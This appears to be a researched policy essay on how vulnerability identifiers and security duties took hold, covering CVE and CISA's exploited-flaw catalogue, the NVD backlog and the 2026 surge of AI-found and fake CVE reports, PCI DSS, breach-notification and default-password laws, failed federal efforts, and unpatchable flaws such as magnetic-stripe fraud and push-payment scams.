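A contract can require a supplier to "fix all serious flaws", but the two sides may then argue over which flaws are serious and whether the supplier knew about them. If the contract refers to CVE IDs, an auditor can scan the machines for those flaws and see which have not been fixed. An ID lets an organisation refer to a flaw in contracts, audits and patching orders without first having to establish which flaw it means.

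US government bodies were early adopters of CVE IDs. NIST recommended them to federal agencies in 2002. In June 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, required certain security applications to use products with CVE IDs. NIST's recommendation came about three years after Mann and Christey's paper, and the first binding requirement came about five years after it, though it applied to only one part of government. Nobody seems to have measured when most vendors began to use the IDs, so the exact date they became common practice is unknown.

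Those rules concerned the use of names, and a duty to repair particular flaws came much later. On 3 November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) opened a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix everything on it. CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of all numbered flaws, and severity scores did not show which ones. Its order, *BOD 22-01*, normally gave agencies two weeks to deal with a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's ID dated from before 2021.

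CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only if it meets three conditions:

- It has a CVE ID.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to.
- There is a clear action that removes the danger, such as installing an update.

A flaw without a CVE ID stays off the catalogue, however many attackers use it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that becoming a CNA, an organization that assigns these IDs, is voluntary. The duty to patch therefore depends on IDs that come mostly from organizations that volunteered to assign them.

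The 2021 order required agencies, as deployers, to install the patches, but placed no obligations on the vendors whose products contained the flaws. CISA granted no waivers but did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Private companies received only a strong recommendation to follow the catalogue.

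The duty then spread to suppliers. In March 2022 FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, issued guidance on the 2021 order for its cloud providers (FedRAMP, 2022, page since archived). In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive (CISA, 2026), which replaced the 2021 order, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but may put off low-risk ones. The directive does not bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with them.

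*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The firm also expects the requirements to appear in future contracts. For cloud providers, FedRAMP (2026) has already made its matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026, six months earlier than planned. It will withdraw certification from services that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027, so a cloud company that fails to deal with numbered flaws can lose its federal customers.

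Flaws that no patch can remove fit badly into this system. The 2021 order required agencies to disconnect any product with a listed flaw if they could not update it. That is reasonable for an old router but much harder to do with a service that a whole department relies on. The guidance for the 2026 directive does not address flaws without a patch, according to the Wiley Rein alert. FedRAMP's rules in effect let a provider meet its duty by containing a flaw. The provider does not have to repair the flaw completely once it has reduced the danger enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

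### A backlog and a funding scare

In February 2024 the contract for the NVD's analysts lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that meeting this deadline would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

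The growing number of flaws was only part of the problem, because NIST also had no strategic plan for the database. CISA began publishing its own enrichment data in May 2024, but NIST did not use it until March 2025 because its system would have shown CISA's work as NIST's own. In the meantime, the two agencies duplicated much of each other's work. Even for flaws that attackers were known to be using, NIST missed the inspectors' one-weekday standard in 34 per cent of cases.

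Although federal agencies had a binding duty to patch, NIST had no comparable duty to supply the data. It has the authority to run the NVD but no specific requirements for the results the database must produce. When NIST fell behind, users had to analyse flaws themselves or buy the information from commercial services.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw, although it had enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," its computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now gives priority to flaws that could have widespread effects and to those in CISA's catalogue. It still lists the others, but labels them "lowest priority". It also no longer routinely calculates its own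 severity score if the CNA has supplied one. It moved all backlogged flaws published before March into a category called "Not Scheduled", which removed them from the queue without analysing them (NIST, 2026).

MITRE runs the CVE list under a contract with CISA, and in April 2025 it looked as if the US government would stop paying for it. The money came through at the last minute, but many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). European and other organisations developed alternatives, including a database run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA kept the shared numbering, though, and in November 2025 it became a "Root" (an organisation that supervises other CNAs) for European bodies. Some of the supervision therefore depends less on the US, but MITRE and CISA still run the central list.

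Vendors and finders kept using CVE IDs through both crises. The practice of numbering flaws was by then stronger than the institutions behind it.

### The flood of 2026

AI tools have since made flaws much easier to find. The vulnerability data firm Craci counted these numbers of new CVE records, according to Rijo:

| Period | New CVE records |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,274 |
| 2023 | 28,312 |
| 2025 | 47,803 |
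| 1 January to 20 October 2026 | 81,927 |

The number of flaws published in 2026 grew faster than forecasters expected. The Commerce Department's inspectors expected the year's total to pass 60,000. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in September, with more than 67,000 flaws already published, the website CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 by the end of the year. On 18 November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000. If these counts are comparable, the total rose by about 33,000 in two months, which is more than the number of flaws published in the whole of 2023.

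Some of the new entries are fictional. The security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs that came from a single repository on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake entries included six supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the fakes had reached the NVD, and that one had the maximum severity score of 10. CNAs can reject an ID after assigning it, and did so 1,787 times in 2025. Until they do, a company whose contract requires it to fix every critical CVE may have to look for a patch that doesn't exist.

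In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", given at an online forum on 30 July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the list exists to name flaws, so a longer list does not mean that the world has become more dangerous. He said that more organisations now report flaws that might once have gone unrecorded, and that only a small fraction need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence likewise told the forum that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number that attackers use.

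CISA's catalogue supports them on this point. By 21 October 2026 the agency had added 270 flaws to it that year, or about one for every 300 new CVE records. The catalogue leaves out attacks that CISA hasn't confirmed and flaws without a clear remedy, so the true share of flaws that are attacked is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

The other reading came from people who process the reports. In the survey responses that the CVE Program (2026) published after the forum, some described ten times as many reports as before, along with duplicates, false alarms, backlogs and burnout. Obviously bad AI reports were becoming rarer, but newer ones looked professional even when they were wrong, and took longer to check. Some respondents said that AI had sped up their own analysis and writing, and a few had noticed no meaningful change. The survey is good evidence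 that teams handling reports are under strain, but not of how widespread the strain is, because the organisers treated it as a trial run and nearly half of the participants worked on receiving or checking reports.

Both readings can be true, because even if attackers use only one flaw in a hundred, someone has to check all hundred to find it. Volunteers who maintain open-source software do much of that work. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation said at the forum that companies that depend on such software should contribute expertise and patches instead of leaving all the work to its maintainers. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should even assign the number.

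Chris Nims of the bank Capital One was more optimistic. He said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw matters than they would need to fix it, and that about 80 per cent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human. If repairs take that little work, the length of the list will matter less, but only for flaws that someone can repair.

The institutions have mostly responded with plans. In August 2026 NIST asked the public for comments by 13 October on how to modernise the NVD. It asked, among other things, whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores were still sufficient, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system. On 22 September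 CISA published a framework for what it calls a "Quality Era", covering the CVE programme's governance, participating organisations, technical infrastructure and record content. The framework suggests possible metrics, such as how often CNAs correct a record after publishing it, but sets no targets or deadlines.

Some CNAs put several flaws under a single ID, which makes it hard for users to tell which flaws they have fixed. According to CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the CVE board decided on 2 September to prepare a rule change under which CNAs "must", rather than "should", give each flaw its own ID. It also planned penalties for CNAs that don't comply, starting with a notice and retraining and ending with possible removal from the programme.

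## How security standards and legal duties formed

A CVE ID lets a contract or a government order refer to one particular flaw. Most security duties are broader, such as a duty to encrypt card numbers or to warn customers after their data is stolen. Card companies, US states and national governments have all created such duties, and their rules for payment cards, stolen personal data and factory-set passwords became binding and stayed binding. In the same decades, Congress never passed a proposed law on software liability, and the US government abandoned two other measures within a few years.

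### Card security by contract

When shops began to sell online, a thief could spend someone else's money with just a card number. The card companies responded by making online merchants liable for every charge that a cardholder or bank disputed, David Hogan of the National Retail Federation recalled at a hearing in March 2009 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

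Visa also wrote security rules for those merchants. It announced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001, according to the payment company Worldpay. MasterCard began its own programme in 2001, according to O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*, and shops that accepted both cards had to follow both sets of rules.

The companies then merged their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It is a *compliance framework*, a written set of security controls that auditors check an organisation against. The first version, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), came out on 15 December and had twelve main requirements. Some left room for judgement, such as restricting access to people who needed it for their work. Others were exact, requiring merchants to install security patches within a month of release and never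 to keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a payment went through, even in encrypted form.

No government enforced any of this. Visa doesn't deal with most merchants directly, so the duty passes through a chain of contracts:

1. Visa requires everyone who stores, processes or transmits its card data to follow the standard.
2. The merchant's own bank, called the *acquirer*, requires the merchant to show each year that it complies.
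3. A small merchant certifies itself, while a large one has to pass an assessment by an approved outside assessor.
4. If a merchant doesn't comply, the card companies can impose fines or stop it from taking their cards.

Few shops could risk losing the ability to take Visa cards. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, told the 2009 hearing that a retailer like his could not survive without them. Visa also offered $20 million in rewards to the largest merchants and published a list of the service providers that had proved their compliance. By the time of the hearing, about 90 per cent of large US merchants and 80 per cent of service providers had proved theirs. The practice therefore became common among large merchants at some point between the end of 2004 and early 2009.

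Compliance became mandatory earlier for companies that process payments for merchants. Visa and MasterCard gave them until 30 June 2005, InternetNews' *CardSystems May Close Doors* reported. That month the public learned that thieves had broken into one of these companies, CardSystems Solutions. The breach exposed more than 40 million accounts, and the thieves definitely took data from at least 200,000, according to *Credit Card Data Processing* (2006), the House Committee on Financial Services' record of a hearing on 21 July 2005. CardSystems had kept customer data that its contract with Visa required it to delete.

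Visa and American Express cancelled their contracts with CardSystems, and MasterCard gave it until 31 August to comply. eWeek's *CardSystems to Congress* reported that CardSystems' chief executive told Congress the company faced "imminent extinction". But Visa and American Express acted only on the day before the hearing. Representative Carolyn Maloney said the card companies had seemed ready to carry on as before until then, and she suspected that the hearing had changed their minds. The contracts gave Visa the power to punish CardSystems, but public attention may have made Visa use it.

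### The duty to warn people whose data was stolen

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees. The state took about a month to notice, and two more weeks to tell the people affected. California's legislature, whose members were among those affected, passed SB 1386 that September, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. Any business or agency that held Californians' personal data now had to tell them, "without unreasonable delay", if an unauthorised person had probably obtained it. The duty applied only to unencrypted data that combined a name with details such as a social security number. Customers could sue for damages if a business broke the law.

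For a year and a half the law attracted little attention elsewhere. Then in February 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal records, wrote to about 35,000 Californians after criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts and bought people's files. It held records on people across the country but at first notified only Californians, whose state was the only one that required it. Attorneys general in other states protested, and the company then notified about 110,000 more people. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

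The ChoicePoint breach prompted other states to pass notification laws. The breach did not depend on a technical flaw, but it showed legislators outside California that their own voters had no right to a warning. By June 2008, 43 states had such laws, according to a news report shared on the BreachExchange mailing list (2008). The last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, followed in 2018, 15 years after the first law took effect, but most states acted in the three years after ChoicePoint. Congress considered a single national rule in 2005, partly because businesses complained about the patchwork of state laws, but did not pass one.

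These dates show how the law spread, but not how many companies obeyed it. Compliance is harder to measure because breaches that companies conceal aren't counted.

#### Did the warnings reduce identity theft?

A company that loses its customers' data doesn't bear most of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the loss. Schneier explains in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that a duty to notify moves some of that cost back to the company. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), this duty is supposed to work mainly by making companies fear for their reputation and sales.

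The best-known test is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which used reports of identity theft that victims had made to the FTC. Because states passed their laws in different years, the researchers could compare the change in the number of reports after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states that had no law yet. Their regression also controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends, according to the abstract of their working paper.

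With data from 2002 to 2007, Romanosky and his colleagues found an average reduction of just 2 per cent, and he told a reporter in 2008 that there didn't seem to be any evidence that the laws worked. The published version, with data to 2009, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Breaches caused at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts, so on these figures the laws prevented about 2 per cent of all known cases.

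The true effect could be larger. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in Ohio, and the comparison between states misses that benefit. A warning letter may also prompt victims to report thefts to the FTC that they otherwise wouldn't have, which would make the law look less effective. On the other hand, states might have passed their laws when identity theft was unusually high, and it could then have fallen anyway.

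An average also hides differences between the laws, which, as Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, vary in whether companies must tell regulators as well as customers, who can sue, and how likely harm must be before the duty applies. More than a decade after the first estimates, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* still called the question "far from settled". Notification has clearly succeeded as a norm, but as far as anyone can tell, it has had only modest success in preventing theft.

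### Default passwords

In the autumn of 2016, a program called Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them to flood other computers with traffic. It broke in by trying about sixty of the manufacturers' default usernames and passwords. On 21 October its traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people in the United States could not reach services such as Twitter and Netflix for hours.

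Default passwords were a well-known weakness long before Mirai. Under the second of the card industry's twelve requirements of 2004, merchants had to change every default password before connecting a system to the network, because hackers often used them. That rule put the duty on the deployer, which suited shops with auditors. But households with devices such as baby monitors are rarely audited, and the owners of some devices that Mirai infected could not change the password. An infected camera usually kept working, so its owner might never notice. Dyn and its customers suffered the loss, and they had no contract with the camera's maker.

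California moved the duty to manufacturers with SB 327, which passed in September 2018 and took effect on 1 January 2020. The law requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. Because "reasonable" is open to dispute, the law adds a simple test for devices that people can log into from outside their home network. The manufacturer meets the standard if each device has its own password, or if the user must set a new one before first use. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

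The British government began with a voluntary code in October 2018, which listed default passwords first. It then made three of the code's points legally binding from 29 April 2024. Makers of connected consumer products may not use universal default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Breaking the law can cost a company up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law thus required private vendors to accept reports of flaws, which the 2020 order to US federal agencies had not done. The EU has since adopted broader product rules in its Cyber Resilience Act.

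The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting point. California's duty took effect a little over three years after Mirai, and Britain's seven and a half years after. But California's binding duty for manufacturers came fifteen years after the card industry's written rule for merchants. People knew about the weakness for most of that time, though no event had made the damage obvious to legislators.

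### Companies that passed the audit

CardSystems had passed a security audit before its breach. According to the company's account in *Written Testimony of John M. Perry* (Perry, 2005), an approved assessor, Cable & Wireless, examined CardSystems in late 2003 and found it "unequivocally" compliant with Visa's programme, the predecessor of PCI DSS, and Visa accepted the result in June 2004. Representative Luis Gutierrez asked how the company could have passed while keeping data it had no right to keep.

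Such cases continued after the joint standard was introduced. On 27 February 2008 the supermarket chain Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate of PCI compliance the next day, while the intruders' software was still collecting card data at its checkouts. Heartland Payment Systems, a large processor, announced a breach in January 2009. It too had complied with the rules, according to ATM Marketplace's *House says Visa, MasterCard are to blame for security hacks, card compromises* (2009). Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December thieves copied about 40 million card numbers from its tills, although the company's monitoring software had raised alarms.

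Defenders of PCI DSS distinguished between passing an audit and staying compliant. Robert Russo of the PCI Security Standards Council told the 2009 hearing that an assessment describes one moment, and that a company can fall out of compliance soon afterwards by delaying a patch. (The card companies had founded the council in 2006 to own the standard, though Visa's *Security Standards* states that Visa still manages enforcement itself.) Joseph Majka of Visa said the company knew of no breach at any organisation that had fully implemented the standard and kept to it.

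That claim could be true even if passing the annual audit made no difference to the risk. Jones counted more than 220 detailed requirements behind the twelve main ones. Investigators who search a large company after a theft will nearly always find that it had missed at least one, and the company then no longer counts as fully compliant.

The hearing's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, asked for hard evidence that the standard had reduced breaches or fraud. Russo answered that his council kept no statistics on breaches or compliance, since only the merchants' banks had the relevant relationships. Majka replied that nobody could know how many breaches the standard had prevented. Data for a better answer probably existed, because the banks tracked which merchants complied and Visa knew which ones had lost card numbers. Comparing breaches at compliant and noncompliant merchants would still need care,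 since a company that passes easily may have had good security anyway.

Majka said merchants had deleted magnetic-stripe data they didn't need to keep, so thieves who broke in no longer found up to five years of it in one place. That improvement doesn't depend on the audits' reliability. Jones, whose company had passed its audits and reported no breach of customer data, said card data was safer than before PCI but would probably have become safer without it.

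The card companies had the power to write the rules and mostly imposed duties on others, which was the retailers' main complaint. Compliance could cost the largest merchants $18 million a year, while the card companies left weaknesses in their own system. If a customer disputed a charge, the merchant had to find the sale by its card number or lose the money, so merchants had to keep numbers they would have preferred to delete. For three years, Michaels had asked its bank to accept encrypted card numbers, but the bank would take them only unencrypted. Hogan called the standard "little more than an elaborate patch" and a way to move risk off the banks' balance sheets. He had an interest in saying so, but his members' proposal to store less data would have removed the thieves' target, which no checklist for merchants could do.

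Opinion in Congress remained divided after the Target breach. At a House hearing in February 2014, one speaker argued against putting technical standards into law, saying that security needs a speed and flexibility that governments lack (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). But industry standards could be slow too. Clarke noted in 2009 that PCI DSS changed only every two years, and only by unanimous consent.

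### Federal efforts that failed

#### Liability for insecure software

Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage, so customers attacked through a flaw in a product rarely recover their losses from its vendor. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Messieh, 2024) recounts proposals to change this going back decades. The Biden administration revived them in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It wanted a law that would stop vendors from using contracts to escape liability when they had failed to take reasonable care, and would give those that followed good development practices some protection from lawsuits.

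Congress never enacted such a law. A major difficulty is defining reasonable care for almost every kind of program. California could write a one-sentence test for passwords, but no comparable test exists for whether a million lines of code were written carefully. The vendors who would pay are also few and well organised, while the customers who would benefit are scattered.

The debate returned in 2026 in a narrower form. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A week later, Wu (2026), in *Democrat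 rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on Representative Lori Trahan's plan for a law that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Other senators want to limit liability instead. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, a November 2026 commentary by the privacy group's head, criticizes a telecommunications security bill that would limit the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. Because the states created the notification duty and the first password law, limiting their power could matter more than the absence of a new federal rule.

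#### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board to review major cyber incidents, similar to the investigators who publicly explain each aviation crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 with members from government and industry. It could not compel anyone to testify or make changes, so its influence depended on publicity. In its best-known report, in 2024, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting Chinese spies read US officials' email.

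On 20 January 2025 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, to end what he called "the misuse of resources". Cybersecurity Dive reported that one of these committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), was then investigating how Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. Its former members said little in public (TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*). In March the department announced that it was ending its discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

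Lawmakers have since proposed replacements. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate attacks carried out with AI and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, after a series of outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by statute would be harder to close because a department could not abolish it with a memo.

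#### Attestations by software vendors

The federal government buys so much software that it has some of the power over vendors that Visa has over shops. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use only software whose producer had signed a statement, called an attestation, that it followed certain secure development practices. The government approved a standard form in March 2024 (dates from MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*).

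The requirement lasted less than two years after that. The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to make it more permanent by writing it into the federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The budget office then cancelled the mandate on 23 January 2026. It said the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had ignored the danger of insecure hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still ask for the form, but a vendor may now face different demands from each agency.

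The attestation form was probably not a heavy burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes for SAFECode, an industry group whose members had to sign the form, and reports that they had not found it especially burdensome. His main complaint was that it covered only some of the recommended practices. "Unproven" is a fairer criticism, because the form recorded what a vendor said about its methods, and an agency could not tell from it whether the product was any safer. But the same objection applies to PCI DSS, which has lasted more than twenty years without better proof. The main difference is that the card companies lose money to fraud, so they want to keep their rule, whereas the attestation had no comparable defender once the administration changed.

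### Why some duties lasted

Where duties lasted, someone had power over the responsible party, outsiders could check whether it met the requirement, and the public could see the loss. Each failed effort lacked at least one of these advantages.

| Effort | Who had leverage | What outsiders could check | Visible loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard | Card companies, through merchants' banks | Twelve requirements, some exact and some vague | Fraudulent charges | Binding since 2005 for processors |
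| Breach notification | States, through fines and lawsuits | Whether people received a letter, once a breach became known | ChoicePoint | Law in every state by 2018 |
| Default passwords | California and Britain, through access to their markets | The password on a new device | Mirai | Binding since 2020 and 2024 |
| Software liability | Courts, if Congress had passed a law | No agreed test of reasonable care | Many attacks, but with disputed causes | Never enacted |
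| Cyber Safety Review Board | Nobody, as it could only recommend | Whether a company followed its advice | Major intrusions | Members dismissed in 2025 |
| Vendor attestations | Federal buyers | A signature, but not the practices behind it | Earlier attacks on federal suppliers | Optional since January 2026 |

Leverage seems to matter most. The board investigated some of the most visible intrusions of its time and made specific recommendations, but it needed the support of the government of the day to exist and relied on companies' goodwill to have any effect. Leverage is also limited when the offender is large. CardSystems lost two of its biggest partners in 2005. After the Heartland breach, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant providers, but it did not penalise merchants that kept using Heartland, and it worked with the company to get it back on the list. Cutting off a major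 processor would have hurt many shops that had done nothing wrong.

An easily checked requirement helps a duty spread, but it can also narrow it. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a camera has its own password, but the camera may still have many other flaws. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee at the 2009 hearing, complained that PCI DSS let companies "check boxes, but not necessarily be secure." A vaguer duty would cover more of what matters but be much harder to enforce. California's password law handles this tradeoff fairly well by combining a general duty with one specific way to satisfy part of it.

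Six cases cannot prove the pattern, especially since anyone looking for common features already knows which efforts lasted. Politics could instead explain the failures. All three were federal, and one administration ended two of them within about a year. If the election had gone differently, the board and the attestations might have lasted longer. But unlike state laws and private contracts, both were vulnerable to a change of administration because they rested on executive decisions, and no outside party had the means or a strong enough interest to continue them.

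A duty to warn can also create the public pressure that later duties need, even if the warnings themselves prevent few thefts. Before notification laws, a company could often keep a theft secret, which left regulators with no visible loss to respond to. Representative Scott Garrett noted in 2005 that MasterCard had disclosed the CardSystems breach although it had no direct obligation to. ChoicePoint had to notify only Californians, and its letters to them led other states to demand the same.

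## Who took responsibility for earlier flaws that could not be patched

An unpatchable flaw usually comes from the way a product works, so removing it means replacing the product or giving up something its users want. Five older cases are the closest comparison to prompt injection: payment cards that thieves could copy, bank transfers that criminals tricked people into making, processors that leaked secrets, Office documents containing harmful programs, and a telephone signalling system with no reliable way to check who was sending instructions. In each case, people kept using the product for years after the flaw became public, and somebody had to bear the losses.

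### Magnetic stripes on payment cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase. *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, explains that anyone with a cheap device can read that data and write it onto another card. No update could prevent this, because a stripe can only store data. A chip can produce a new code for each transaction, so a thief can't reuse a recorded code. But the chip helps only if the bank replaces the card and the shop replaces its terminal.

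The British banks that issued cards bore most of the losses from fraud. Shops would have to buy the new terminals, but they saw little reason to spend money to reduce the banks' losses. The card networks changed that with a *liability shift*, a rule that moves the cost of an attack to a party that could have prevented it. If a thief misused a chip and PIN card in a shop without the right terminal, the shop now paid. The bank still paid if it had not issued a chip card, or if both sides had upgraded.

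The British rule took effect on 1 January 2005. (King gives July, but Pinsent Masons' *Most UK retailers missed Chip & PIN deadline*, published that January, says the rule was already in force.) Researchers who visited almost 500 outlets just after the deadline found fewer than half of them ready. By the end of August 2006, customers were using a PIN in 99.8 per cent of chip transactions.

Card fraud fell by 13 per cent in 2005, to £439 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS*. In the same year, fraud by internet, phone and mail order rose by 21 per cent. The later figures, which Murdoch (2010), in *Chip & PIN 5 years on*, presented to American central bankers, were worse:

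| Type of UK card fraud | Losses in 2008 | Change since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | £54.1 million | Down 53% |
| Cards stolen in the post | £10.2 million | Down 86% |
| Counterfeit cards | £169.8 million | Up 31% |
| Internet, phone and mail order | £328.4 million | Up 118% |

Counterfeiting grew because chip cards still had a magnetic stripe, as a backup and for use in countries without chip terminals. Criminals copied the stripe in Britain and used the copy abroad. This fraud declined as other countries adopted chips, and by 2010 losses from counterfeit cards were 63 per cent lower than in 2004.

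The fraud that moved online was harder to stop, because an online shopper doesn't insert a chip card into a terminal. The liability shift did not cause all of the increase, since online shopping was also growing. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reported that the value of online shopping had risen by 524 per cent since 2001, while losses from remote purchases had risen by 243 per cent. Computer Weekly reported that those losses still came to £423.5 million in 2025.

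Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, estimated that the British change cost £1 billion to £2 billion. He doubted anyone could be certain the change was worthwhile, because nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without it.

#### The American version

American card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would shift liability on 1 October 2015, more than ten years after Britain. Petrol stations had until October 2020. The same pattern appeared within a year. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total rose by about $400 million.

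Even the in-person gains were partly temporary. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed tracked debit card fraud through 2021, by which time most in-person payments used the chip. On networks that traditionally use a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 to 1.7 cents per $100 of in-person spending. On networks that traditionally use a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard, it fell from 9.0 cents to 6.6 in 2017 but returned to 9.1 in 2021. In France and Australia, it was about 0.1 cents. Hayashi suspects that criminals copied stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that terminals would read the stripe instead. The signature networks also did not require the PIN that most other countries required, and fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled.

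The shift moved the losses. On the signature networks, merchants lost 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud in 2021, while issuers lost 4.3 cents. The shift got shops in both countries to buy terminals, but it reduced fraud only for the payments it covered, and less so wherever the magnetic stripe still worked.

### Customers who sent money to criminals

An *authorised push payment* is a transfer that a customer tells their bank to make. If a criminal poses as a solicitor and persuades a house buyer to send the deposit to the wrong account, the bank's systems still work correctly, because the right customer logged in and asked for the payment.

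British banks used to process fast transfers without checking whether the payee's name matched the account number. They later added this check, but it could do little about the typical transfer scam. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Which? authorised push payments super-complaint* (2016) estimated that in 85 to 95 per cent of transfer scams, the money reached the person the victim meant to pay, who was a criminal.

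At first, customers took the blame and bore the losses. The operator of the fast payment system compared its service to cash and told people to protect themselves. Banks had to refund most customers if a thief got into their accounts, but seldom had to if the thief talked them into sending the money.

The consumer group Which? challenged this on 23 September 2016 with a super-complaint, a formal complaint that the regulator must answer within 90 days. *Consumer safeguards in the market for push payments* (2016) argued that banks were much better placed than customers to stop the scams but had little incentive to do so, because a bank that searched its own books for criminals' accounts would mostly protect other banks' customers. Which? wanted banks to bear the losses unless the customer had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

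The regulator refused that December, saying the evidence was too weak to justify making banks liable and that doing so might have unintended consequences. But it accepted part of the argument, finding that the sending bank's interests were broadly in line with its customer's, while the receiving bank had weaker reasons to act. It also asked the industry to start collecting proper statistics, because nobody knew whether there were tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of scams a year.

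A voluntary code followed in 2019. By 2022 it covered about 90 per cent of the relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. In 2023 the banks that had signed the code refunded 68 per cent of what their customers lost, compared with 17 per cent at other banks, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. So the code helped a good deal, but customers' chances of a refund still depended on their bank, and even the signatories applied the code differently.

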